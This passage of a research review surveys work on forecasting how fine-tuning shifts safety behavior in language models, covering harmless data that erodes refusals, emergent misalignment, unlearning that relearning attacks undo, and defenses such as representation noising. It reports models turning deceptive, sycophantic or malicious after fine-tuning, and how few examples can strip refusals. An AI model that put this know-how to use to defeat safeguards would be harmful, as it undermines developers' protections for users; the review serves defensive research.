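The forecast for a pair of values was the cosine similarity of their vectors. The best activation-based methods, including persona vectors, had a rank correlation of 0.45 with G. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave only 0.05, so the model's representations of the values contain a good deal of information that the descriptions do not. No method based on cosine similarity could have scored above about 0.89, because cosine similarity is the same in both directions, whereas training on honesty might affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty.

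A rank correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in ranks. This is strong enough to help choose which side effects to test, but too weak to replace the tests. Each set of experiments also used a fixed amount of training data, with 4,000 preference pairs per value in one and filtered answers to 5,000 prompts per value in the other.

Another approach uses the fine-tuning data rather than the model's internals. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tested for 16 failures, including sycophancy and deception. They tried to predict whether each failure would increase significantly, by more than it does after harmless fine-tuning. In their system, a language model scores how strongly and how broadly the dataset encourages misconduct. A simple regression then combines these scores with how common the failure was in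 earlier runs and how often the model being fine-tuned chose the bad answer before fine-tuning.

They tested it on five stronger models and on unseen datasets. Its AUROC was 0.80, so about 80% of the time it gave a higher probability to a case where the failure emerged than to one where the failure did not. Guessing would score 0.5. Frontier language models asked for a direct forecast scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and target models asked about their own future behavior scored 0.45.

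One of the four inputs, how often the model already misbehaves, resembles a test for latent behavior. Used alone, it scored 0.41, slightly worse than guessing. This counts somewhat against the idea that a visible tendency makes a behavior easier to bring out, although the measure came from multiple-choice questions and a model that already fails often has less room to get worse. Which dataset was used mattered more than which model or which failure was tested, and measurements of the starting model alone can't capture differences between datasets.

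Chen, Lee and colleagues did not compare their system with one that uses activations, so the result doesn't show that reading data forecasts changes in behavior better than measuring geometry does. They could not have obtained activations for GPT-4.1, the only proprietary model among the five they tested on.

A forecast also has to predict which behavior will change. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misconduct in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which kinds of misconduct had increased, so a correct prediction of the overall rate might still miss the behavior a developer cares about.

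### How far it will change

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict the rate of a behavior after fine-tuning. They ran the training examples through the original model, averaged the representations at the last token, and added a multiple of that average to the model's activations while it answered test questions. This is meant to imitate the effect of training on the data. The method took between a tenth and about a quarter of the computing time of fine-tuning.

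Their hardest datasets looked harmless and had no visible connection with the preference they produced. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, as the share of answers that named the target as the model's favorite:

| Hidden preference in the data | Before | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
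| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Predicting the direction of the change correctly in three cases out of four is an achievement, since keyword searches and a language model reading the data detected nothing. But the predicted size of the change can be far off. The forecast for Reagan missed by 76 percentage points and put the rate on the wrong side of 50%. The predictions also depend on how strongly one adds the average. The researchers reported the best result over a range of strengths, and someone who hadn't yet fine-tuned the model wouldn't know which strength to choose.

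They also varied how many examples they averaged. At one fixed strength, the prediction for Reagan was 15.6% with four examples and 16.6% with 256. They present this as an advantage, since a few examples are enough to make the forecast. It also shows why the method can't predict how many examples fine-tuning needs. Fine-tuning on four examples would surely have a different effect from fine-tuning on the full 8,747, but the forecast is nearly the same for both. The strength of the addition could perhaps stand in for the amount of training, but someone would have to work out the conversion from real fine-tuning runs.

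### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

The first attempts to forecast damage to refusals concerned the data more than the model. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, asked which harmless examples would do the most damage to Llama-2-7B-Chat. One of their methods picked the examples whose final representations were most similar to those of known harmful examples. Another compared gradients. If training takes one step of size η on example z, the loss on a harmful example z′ falls by approximately

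η · ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′)

so a harmless example whose gradient points the same way as a harmful one should teach the model to comply. They fine-tuned on 100 selected examples from two public instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, and measured how often the model then gave the worst possible answer to a harmful request:

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
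| 100 chosen by representation | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 chosen by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| The whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

A hundred openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, so the best harmless selection did at least as much damage. Training on a hundred well-chosen Alpaca examples is enough to reach a 50% threshold, but training on the whole dataset of tens of thousands is not. The comparison isn't exact, because the model saw the selected examples five times and the whole dataset once. Still, the number of harmless examples used means little unless one also says which examples they were.

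In principle, the gradient formula could predict how many examples fine-tuning needs. If the loss on harmful answers has to fall by 2, and each example lowers it by 0.02, a hundred examples should be enough. This would work only if the gradients stayed constant as the weights changed, which the curvature view gives good reason to doubt. He et al. also rescaled the gradients because the raw scores favored short answers. The rescaled scores can rank examples, but their sum no longer gives the fall in the loss.

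Even the ranking can fail badly. When it used only gradient similarity to harmful examples, fine-tuning on the 100 top-ranked Dolly examples led to harmful answers 4.9% of the time, compared with 47.9% for the 100 bottom-ranked ones. The ranking came out in the expected order only when it also favored examples whose gradients were unlike those of safe answers to the same harmful requests. Many of the selected examples were lists or math problems, so similarity to harmful data may partly reflect an answer's format, which is an unreliable basis for forecasts about new datasets.

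Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, suggest a more specific reason why harmless data can do harm. Each of their training examples pairs a harmless instruction that the model tends to refuse, usually because it sounds dangerous, with a helpful answer. Training on these examples teaches the model to answer instead of refusing, just as harmful fine-tuning does. They studied when this change carries over to harmful requests.

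They inserted words that trigger refusals into harmless instructions and varied only how many there were and where they went. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Trigger words | Instructions refused before training | Harmful requests not refused after training |
|---|---|---|
| Four at the start | 100% | 17% |
| Four at the end | 94% | 5% |
| Four scattered | 91% | 69% |
| One scattered | 33% | 11% |

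The damage was large only when the model initially refused most of the instructions and the trigger words had no fixed position. If the words always come at the end, the model can learn to ignore the end of the instruction and keep its other refusals. Lovering and colleagues studied the same kind of competition between rules, in which the number of examples needed depends on whether an easier rule also fits. Each condition had only one training run, but the gap between 5% and 69% is too large to dismiss.

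Wang, Hu and colleagues tested how easily a linear probe could distinguish the altered instructions from the originals in the model before fine-tuning. When they had inserted a literal string, eight examples and a single direction were enough, regardless of the string's position. Because the probe was perfect in all these conditions, its accuracy can't explain why one condition did fourteen times as much damage as another. However, detecting an inserted string is among the easiest tasks for a probe, and one that tested whether the model represents the request as harmful might have distinguished the conditions.

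A measurement of the model's output predicted the change in behavior better. The researchers rewrote the instructions in full instead of inserting words, producing four datasets of 100 examples that had the same answers and differed only in how likely the model was to refuse. As the average loss on a standard refusal fell from 1.19 to 0.89, 0.58 and 0.26, the fine-tuned model's harmfulness on a five-point scale rose from 1.07 to 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. The loss can be measured before training and without a probe, and it forecast how far behavior would change, but the evidence is limited to four datasets with one run each.

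### Why narrow training spreads

Emergent misalignment is especially hard to forecast because the behavior that changes is absent from the fine-tuning data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The thousands of examples of insecure code fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "behave badly". It is not obvious why a model would learn the broad rule when the narrow one is enough to fit the examples.

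Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that the broadly misaligned solution is more efficient than the narrow one, meaning that a weight change of a given size lowers the training loss further. It is also more stable, meaning that disturbing the weights raises the loss less. They could train a narrowly misaligned model only by adding a penalty for changing its behavior elsewhere. This explanation fits mainly with the view that the shape of the loss determines which solution training finds. Gradient descent usually finds a solution that needs a small weight change before one that needs a large change, even if both fit the data.

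Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution that ordinary training might find without a penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with various learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised the rate to push the model out of the solution it had settled into. No run produced a model with an equally low training loss and much better general behavior. This is consistent with the broad solution being easier to reach, but the result comes from one dataset and one model, and varying the schedule is an imprecise way to search for a narrow solution.

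A model's representations before fine-tuning help predict which prompts will draw malicious answers afterward. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* used these representations to measure how far each of 822 ordinary user prompts lay from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more malicious answers. The rank correlation between distance and malicious answers averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning.

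That figure probably makes individual prompts look more predictable than they are, because the analysis averaged them in groups of up to 20 and used the best layer. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues predicted scores for single questions from earlier activations and explained 20 to 50% of the variance. Prompts that leave more freedom in the answer also tended to lie closer to three of the four training datasets. This could explain some of the correlation for those three, but not for the fourth, insecure code, where the pattern was missing. Distance also did not predict differences in score between prompts that differed only in wording or in a few random tokens at the end. A direction fitted to the misaligned model's own scores did predict those differences, but fitting it requires training that model first.

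Emergent misalignment can move a model along different directions depending on the training data, so a developer who measures a single "evil" direction in advance may miss some cases. Models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice had similar misalignment directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Format seems to be part of the reason, since rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut the rate of misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

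Geometry is better at predicting which prompts the misconduct will spread to than at explaining why the broad solution is easier to learn. The best evidence on how easily each solution is learned comes from weight changes and the loss, and none of this work compares how many examples each solution needs.

It is also unclear how much of the effect depends on bad data, and a forecast based only on whether the data is malicious would miss some cases. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 5.9% and 4.5% of coherent responses after training on unusual aesthetic and scatological preferences with no malicious content, comparable to the 4.0% another team had reported for insecure code. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that secure code raised Qwen3-14B's rate of unsafe answers slightly more than insecure code did.

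*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) shows that example counts can mislead. A few good examples initially seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost at once, but much of this effect depended on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the experiment controlled for length, the models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. The same check would be worth running on the one-example repairs of refusals, since a refusal is usually much shorter than a harmful answer.

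### What a probe's score measures

Most of these forecasts assume that a direction found in the representations is something the model uses. Probes have a long history of succeeding for other reasons. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by Hewitt and Liang, introduced the standard check. They gave each word type a random label, trained the same kind of probe to predict it, and defined

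selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random task

A probe that predicts random labels almost as well as real ones is probably memorizing words. In Voita and Titov's experiment on ELMo, accuracy was 2.6 points higher on the random labels than on the real ones.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for differing from the real task in more than randomness, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always gets the same label in the control. Selectivity also shows only whether the information is in the representation, not whether the model uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models on tasks for which a property such as tense was useless, and probes could still read it. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties from representations and found that a probe's accuracy did not indicate how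 much the model's performance depended on the property. A probe can therefore read a concept that is irrelevant to a behavior. In that case, the concept's readability shouldn't predict how many examples fine-tuning needs to bring out or remove the behavior.

The choice of prompts creates another problem. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes meant to detect whether a model registers that it is being tested. Researchers build these probes by subtracting the average representation of prompts that suggest ordinary use from the average for prompts that announce a test, much as they build refusal directions. Noël paired each of six ways of announcing a test with each of six ways of suggesting ordinary use, kept the task identical, and scored the 36 resulting directions on the same 400 items.

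Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between the score and model size was +0.94 with one pair of wordings and −0.82 with another. Only 0.8% of the variance in scores came from differences between the models. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings averaged 0.37. Using more wordings would raise a measure of reliability from 0.018 to as much as 0.54, while adding test items would barely improve it.

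The choice of wording matters most when a developer compares models, for example to find out which one's refusals would take the most examples to remove, because a ranking based on one wording could reverse with another. It matters less for comparing concepts within one model, as Mehri and Schütze did. In research on persona vectors, Moskvoretskii and colleagues took the small precaution of using five phrasings of each instruction, but nobody has shown whether five is enough.

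The number of training examples a probe needs also varies by concept. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, and replies that follow the user's instruction. All three probes reached an AUROC of about 0.98 when given plenty of data from the test distribution. But the median number of samples needed for half of the improvement was 22 for the first two concepts and 164 for instruction-following.

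As few-shot theory predicts, the concepts reached equal final accuracy with very different amounts of data, but not for the reason the theory gives. Within any single kind of conversation, the probe needed a median of 7 to 11 samples, whichever concept it was learning. The concepts differed in how well training on one kind carried over to the others. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes situation scored 0.98 on the remaining kinds, while the equivalent probe for instruction-following scored 0.80. A model can fail to follow an instruction by refusing needlessly or by contradicting a document, and learning to detect one of these failures helps little in detecting the other.

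Fine-tuning might work the same way. If so, the number of examples needed would depend on how many kinds of situation the test covers and how well training on one carries over to the rest. Yang and colleagues found that harmful compliance carries over extremely well, even to other languages. It also takes few examples to bring out, which is consistent with this idea, but no study has measured carry-over in advance and compared it with the number of fine-tuning examples a behavior needed.

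### Interventions and held-out forecasts

Researchers who use directions can answer these criticisms well by intervening on a direction, as they do with refusal directions, and checking that it affects behavior. Interventions can also show that a direction is wrong. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, removing a model's own misalignment direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing one taken from a model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%.

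*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will help when copied into a run where the model answers directly. Early states help more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper rules this out with controls that compare states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed these controls.

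An intervention shows that a direction affects what the model writes now, but not whether gradient descent will use that direction or how many examples it would take. Researchers can set a steering vector to any strength, whereas fine-tuning has to build up its effect from the data.

The other reply is to test forecasts on cases that played no part in developing them. A measurement that predicts what happens to new models and datasets is useful even when nobody knows exactly what it measures. Liu and colleagues built their value vectors from generic examples unrelated to the later training data, which makes their correlation of 0.45 more credible than a higher one tuned to the outcome. Chen, Lee and colleagues held out both models and datasets at the same time. However, they measured outcomes with multiple-choice questions, and when they used the forecasts to clean up a dataset, the benefit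 was clearer on those questions than in open conversation.

### The nearest thing to a forecast of the example count

None of these studies forecasts how many examples are needed to bring out or remove a safety-relevant behavior. Most fix the number of examples and predict what happens, but such a forecast still gives a bound on the number needed. When the system in *Alignment Forecasting* predicts that 1,000 examples will significantly increase deception, it implies that at most 1,000 are needed for an increase of that size. When it predicts no such increase, more examples should be needed, or the dataset may never produce the behavior. The system was right 69.7% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes.

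Repeating the test with 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 examples would narrow the bound on the number needed to a range. In a slightly similar test, Chen, Lee and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of an ordinary dataset with flawed examples. For sycophancy in one dataset, failures became only slightly more common as their share rose, which suggests that in many cases fewer flawed examples than the 10% mixture contained would have been enough.

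*Safety Offset Learning* contains a fuller series. In a set of 1,000 examples, raising the share of harmless-but-refused instructions from 10% to 100% increased the rate at which the model failed to refuse harmful requests from 11% to 94%, with most of the rise coming after 70%. A curve like this shows how many examples are needed, but only after all the training has been run. The researchers compared a promising measurement taken before training, the loss on a refusal, with harmfulness after 100 examples, but did not check whether it also predicts where the curve steepens.

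## Whether altering representations changes how many examples are needed

A concept that appears often in pretraining may become both easy to detect with a probe and quick for fine-tuning to use, without one causing the other. Researchers could not settle this by measuring more models. They would have to change the representation and see whether the number of examples fine-tuning needs changes too.

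In the closest experiments, researchers suppress one of a model's abilities, altering its representations on purpose or as a side effect, and then measure how much training brings the ability back. Most of these experiments count gradient steps or tokens instead of distinct examples, so the results are only indirect evidence of how many examples are needed.

### Identical answers, different recovery

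Unlearning is training meant to remove specific knowledge or abilities from a model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that behaves as if it had never learned something is also slow to relearn it. They trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages, until the two almost agreed. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the same outputs.

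All three models now made nearly the same predictions. But when the researchers trained the models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one improved quickly, while the other two improved slowly and at similar rates. The result was the same when the ability to remove was multiplication and division. A model's starting behavior therefore does not determine how much training it needs to recover an ability.

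The result suggests a way to make unlearning last, which is to train a fresh network to copy the unlearned model's outputs, a process called distillation. The copies relearned much more slowly than the models they had copied. A cheaper version damages the unlearned model's weights θ instead of starting again:

θ_new = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here N is random noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a little noise, and distillation then repairs the model. Larger values of α made relearning slower, and the repair required more compute. This steady relationship is good evidence that the damage slows relearning, but the damage is to all the weights rather than a change in how the model represents one concept.

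Ordinary unlearning leaves in the model much of the information it is meant to remove. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trains a small decoder on each layer of unlearned models to produce the supposedly forgotten answers, then tests it on answers left out of its training. The decoders could still recover the information across various unlearning methods and three benchmarks.

However, a probe can score above chance even when the knowledge is absent. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a linear probe recognized one class of images 98.2% of the time in the original network and 45.1% of the time in a network retrained without that class. Guessing among the ten classes would score 10%. An unlearned model should therefore be compared with a model that never learned the material, rather than with chance.

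### Behavior disappears before the representation does

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tracked behavior and representations through the same fine-tuning run. The researchers trained transformers on an artificial language in which each symbol can expand in six ways, then continued training on text that used only three of them. The models soon stopped producing the other three. To test whether the models still understood these forms, the researchers replaced a permitted form with an excluded one that had the same meaning, and compared the representations. The two representations stayed almost identical until the models had trained for orders of magnitude more steps than they took to stop producing the excluded forms. Linear probes gave the same result.

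Tripling the learning rate made the behavior disappear about three times as fast, but made the representation decay about nine times as fast. According to Luo and colleagues, this is because the representation's slow decay behaves like accumulated random noise. Random pushes partly cancel, so the distance they cover grows only with the square root of the number of steps, whereas pushes in a consistent direction add up in proportion to that number.

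Their experiment with real languages is more relevant to the example count. They trained a model on English and French, then on English alone. It stopped writing French long before step 100, but its representations of French only began to deteriorate around then. When the researchers put French back into the training data, versions of the model from before the deterioration recovered it immediately, while later versions relearned it much less well. Both groups had already stopped writing French, so they behaved similarly before relearning even though their representations differed.

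This is close to the test needed to evaluate the readability view. But the later models had also been trained for longer and had moved further from their original weights, and either difference might slow relearning. The researchers measured whether the model represented coherent French differently from shuffled French, a much broader property than the readability of one concept. In larger code-writing models, they found a similar separation only in some cases.

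### The directions that recover first

Some changes to a representation are easier to undo than others. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found that unlearning mostly moves representations along the directions in which they already vary most, and that further training quickly reverses those movements. In their simplified theory, the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction k after T steps is

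1 − exp(−cσ_k²T)

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. By the time one direction has recovered 90%, another with a hundredth of its variance has recovered about 2.3%.

They then changed the unlearning method so that it ignored the dominant directions and worked on the minor ones. As a control, they made it ignore the same number of middle-ranking or random directions instead. After unlearning, they retrained the model on 80% of the removed facts and tested it on the other 20%. Any recovery therefore had to come mainly from knowledge that the model still held, because the retraining did not teach the tested facts. The table shows accuracy on two tests of hazardous knowledge, on which Llama-3.1-8B originally scored 57.6% and 64.0%:

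| Directions ignored in unlearning | Cybersecurity, after unlearning | Cybersecurity, after retraining | Biology, after unlearning | Biology, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Middle-ranking | 19.6% | 36.9% | 22.5% | 29.3% |
| Random | 19.9% | 37.6% | 21.6% | 29.7% |

Scores on general knowledge were almost the same in all three versions, so general damage doesn't explain the difference. Retraining raised the cybersecurity score by 5.7 points in the first row and 17.4 in the second, but comparing these gains overstates the method's benefit. Guessing would score 25% on these four-choice questions, and part of the larger gain only brought the score back up to that level. The final scores differ by about five points.

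In the experiment, recovery after a fixed amount of retraining depended modestly on which directions unlearning changed. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of readability, because a probe trained on enough labels can read a concept well even along a minor direction.

### Forgetting toward a concept

One common unlearning method, representation misdirection, trains the model to move its representations of unwanted text toward a random direction. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, replaced the random direction with one that a linear probe had found for a concept such as truthfulness. The training target for each unwanted text was

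original representation + c·v

where v is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and c sets the strength. They applied this to text about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, then tested the model on other subjects. These are the results for Mistral-7B:

| Version | Hazardous knowledge | General knowledge | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.7% | 59.6% | 28.2% |
| Moved toward a random direction | 25.5% | 53.6% | 28.6% |
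| Moved toward truthfulness | 25.0% | 53.0% | 34.1% |

The two unlearned versions forgot to about the same degree, but only one became more truthful. Removing the truthfulness component from the representations, instead of adding to it, lowered the truthfulness score to 24.1%. Dang and colleagues also shifted sentiment, refusal and the language of the answers in this way. The random direction is a fair control because, in 4,096 dimensions, its cosine similarity with any given concept's direction is within 0.05 of zero about 99% of the time.

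The side effects can also be harmful. Using a direction from negative to positive sentiment lowered Mistral's accuracy at recognizing negative reviews from 95.3% to 55.4%, while using a random direction lowered it only to 93.9%.

These results support part of the readability view. The model's later layers evidently respond to the directions the probes found, and a change trained on one subject carries over to others. But as with steering, the researchers supplied the direction, so the results don't show how many ordinary demonstrations would be needed for the same effect.

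### Representation noising

An earlier defense tried to make harmful features hard to recover before anyone fine-tuned the model. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with a loss of three parts. One preserved its performance on harmless text, another made harmful answers less likely, and the third pushed the representations of harmful text toward random noise. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful examples and scored its answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness:

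| Starting model | Before | After 1,000 examples | After 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Extra safety training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Defense without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Full defense | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random weights | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.86 |

With the threshold at 0.4, the defense raised the number of examples needed from at most 1,000 to more than 10,000 at this learning rate. It also made the harmful information less readable: a linear probe was less accurate at telling harmful inputs from harmless ones in the noised model than in the original, and harmful fine-tuning did not restore its accuracy. Without the noise term, the defense left the harmful information in place and failed by 10,000 examples. The two defended models had the same score before the attack, and the less readable one withstood more examples, as the readability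 view predicts.

That explanation doesn't fully account for the last row. A network with random weights contains no information about harmful requests, yet training on 1,000 examples brought it to 0.46. If noising only removed information, the defended model should have been at least as easy to train as the random network. Rosati and colleagues give this row little weight because a random network can score highly by mimicking the training text. But the defended model didn't learn to do that, so noising probably also obstructed training on harmful examples in some other way. The model still learned harmless tasks as well as before, so noising did not obstruct training in general.

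Rosati and colleagues also report that the protection could fail under stronger fine-tuning and did not carry over to a different set of harmful questions. When Lee and colleagues tested the method on removing Korean and arithmetic, its protection also weakened badly under longer relearning.

### Holding representations in place during fine-tuning

Some defenses, like the protection for an answer's first tokens, act during fine-tuning. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) add a penalty when the model's final hidden state on a few harmful requests moves away from its original position. The model computes its next token from this state. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary tasks mixed with harmful examples, which made up 10% of the data, or about 100 examples in most runs. The average share of harmful answers was 70.7% without the penalty and 5.7% with it, and performance on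 the ordinary tasks was unchanged.

Holding the final hidden state for a request fixed also fixes the start of the answer, as expected. The informative result is that eight anchor requests protected the model on a thousand others, and even one anchor kept the share below 10%. Harmful requests must have much in common in that last representation, which fits the earlier finding that training on one refusal can repair a damaged model.

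Lu and colleagues also found that the total distance a representation moves is a poor measure of safety. In one run, that distance stayed nearly constant while the share of harmful answers rose from 12% to 59%. Training on harmless tasks moved representations further than this run did. Anyone building a defense or making a forecast therefore has to track particular directions, as Asif and Amiri did with the refusal cone.

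Other defenses simulate the damage in advance and train the model to withstand it. Vaccine trains the model to stay safe when its activations shift in the most harmful direction, and Booster trains it so that a simulated step of harmful fine-tuning makes little progress. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) combined the two in Llama-2-7B. After harmful fine-tuning, the model with both defenses had the lowest score for harmful content, 0.315, but a version with only the Booster component refused most often, 50% of the time.

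The evidence for this trade-off is very weak, because the researchers used ten prompts and one run for each version. Five refusals out of ten are compatible with a true refusal rate from about 19% to 81%. If the trade-off is real, the same defense could have different effects on the number of examples needed to stop a model refusing and the number needed to make its answers harmful.

How well these defenses work also depends on how the model is fine-tuned. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned for longer, and models defended with Vaccine or Booster gave harmful answers 62.5% and 62.3% of the time on average, respectively, not far below the 70.7% for an undefended model.

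### Knowledge that never forms

Filtering the pretraining data prevents a representation from forming, rather than suppressing it later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to hazardous biology. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on two passes through about 24,000 documents from that field. The models substantially resisted relearning over 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had consistently failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

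Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text rapidly undid circuit-breaking, the technique that disrupts harmful representations, but did not improve the filtered models' answers about hazardous biology. The text wasn't meant to teach hazardous biology, so the circuit-broken models must still have contained that information. The filtered models could use such information when a passage in the prompt supplied it, which suggests that filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use them.

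O'Brien and colleagues judged the models by their answers to questions. Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026) also used probes. They removed medical text from pretraining, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Then they fine-tuned each model on medical text until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. A model that had undergone representation misdirection needed one-thirteenth as many tokens as one whose pretraining data had individual medical tokens removed, even though it started out much worse at predicting medical text.

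Yet a linear probe could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in an unfiltered one, and the gap was smaller in larger models. Anyone using that probe to predict how quickly medical knowledge would return would have been badly wrong. A more specific probe, which separated text about neurology from text about infectious disease, did reveal the loss because it performed worse on the filtered models. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models recognized medical text mainly as unfamiliar.

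That coarse distinction is enough for some behaviors, such as refusing medical questions. When the researchers trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer others, the model with medical tokens removed refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The filtered model therefore learned to refuse medical questions quickly, even though it was slow to relearn medicine. This fits the readability view if the probe measures the distinction that the behavior needs, since a correct diagnosis depends on much finer distinctions than a refusal does.

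Filtering sometimes leaves more behind. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that probes could still read some information about the excluded material from a genome model trained on filtered data, and that fine-tuning quickly restored some of the missing ability. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another approach, which confines unwanted knowledge to designated parameters during pretraining. This approach also resisted harmful fine-tuning better than unlearning after pretraining did.

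### What else the interventions change

Each of these methods changes more than readability. Distillation into a fresh network replaces every weight, and filtering changes what the model knows. Representation misdirection lowered Mistral's general knowledge score by about six percentage points, and that loss alone may make the model learn more slowly.

Altering representations can also change the gradient without changing how readable the information in them is. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) shows this in a simple setting, where a linear probe is trained for a harmful task on a linear feature extractor. The method reshapes the features so that the loss curves far more sharply in some directions than in others. The condition number, κ, is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. With a step size that suits the steepest direction, gradient descent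 takes about 2.3κ steps to remove 90% of the error in the flattest one, or about 22 steps when κ is 10 and 2,300 when κ is 1,000. As long as the reshaping is reversible, a fully trained probe is equally accurate in both cases.

The speed of harmful training depends on the size of the gradients as well as on curvature, as the third view would predict. According to *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), harmful training can still progress quickly despite a high condition number when the gradients near the released weights are large. Speed also depends on the training procedure, so a defense can raise the number of steps needed under one procedure and barely change it under another.

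Slowing down gradient descent raises the number of examples needed only if the procedure limits the number of passes over the data. Rosati and colleagues varied the number of examples directly, so their result is easier to interpret on this question than most of the others.

### A test that changes readability alone

A clean test would apply the same fine-tuning to models that start with the same behavior but differ in how accurately a linear probe can detect the relevant concept. For refusals, researchers could train several copies of one model with two extra terms in the loss. One term would raise or lower the probe's accuracy at detecting harmful requests. The other would penalize changes in the model's output probabilities, so that all the copies keep refusing as before. Lee and colleagues showed that training can match two models' outputs very closely, but lowering the probe's accuracy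 without changing refusals may be harder if refusals depend on the directions the probe uses.

For an ability that training has already suppressed, the results from Luo and colleagues suggest another way to alter its representation. When they added a pull toward the pretrained weights, the behavior disappeared as quickly as before, but the representation could survive. Strong weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, made the representation deteriorate sooner. Researchers could therefore train copies of a model for the same number of steps and end up with similar behavior but different representations.

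They would then measure how many examples each copy needed, using the same 13 dataset sizes and three repeats as in the proposed experiment on 50 behaviors. They would compare each copy with a partner in which the same treatment had altered an unrelated concept of similar variance. If a copy and its partner both needed more examples, the treatment itself would be responsible, not the readability of harm. With five levels of readability, the copies and their partners would require 390 runs. The researchers should repeat at least some of these runs with other learning rates and training methods.

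Training can hide a concept from one probe while leaving it readable in another direction. To check the treatment, the researchers would therefore have to train new probes afterward, including nonlinear ones, with both few and many labels. They could also compare the representations as a whole before and after, using similarity measures like those in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), to see how much else had changed.

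Reversing the change would provide the strongest confirmation. *Lost but not erased* (2026) reports a similar test on speech models that learned one language and then switched to another. These models relearned their first language faster than control models did. Swapping layers between the two kinds of model reduced this advantage most when the swapped layers were the earliest ones, which held traces of the lost language's sounds. In the refusal experiment, putting the original layers back into a less readable copy should bring the number of examples it needs back down.

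Changing a representation usually changes the gradient too, because the update to each weight matrix depends on the representations that enter it. If less readable copies needed more examples, but the difference vanished among copies with similar slope and curvature, the readability view could still be right, because readability might affect the example count by changing the gradient. The first and third views would then describe two stages of the same process.
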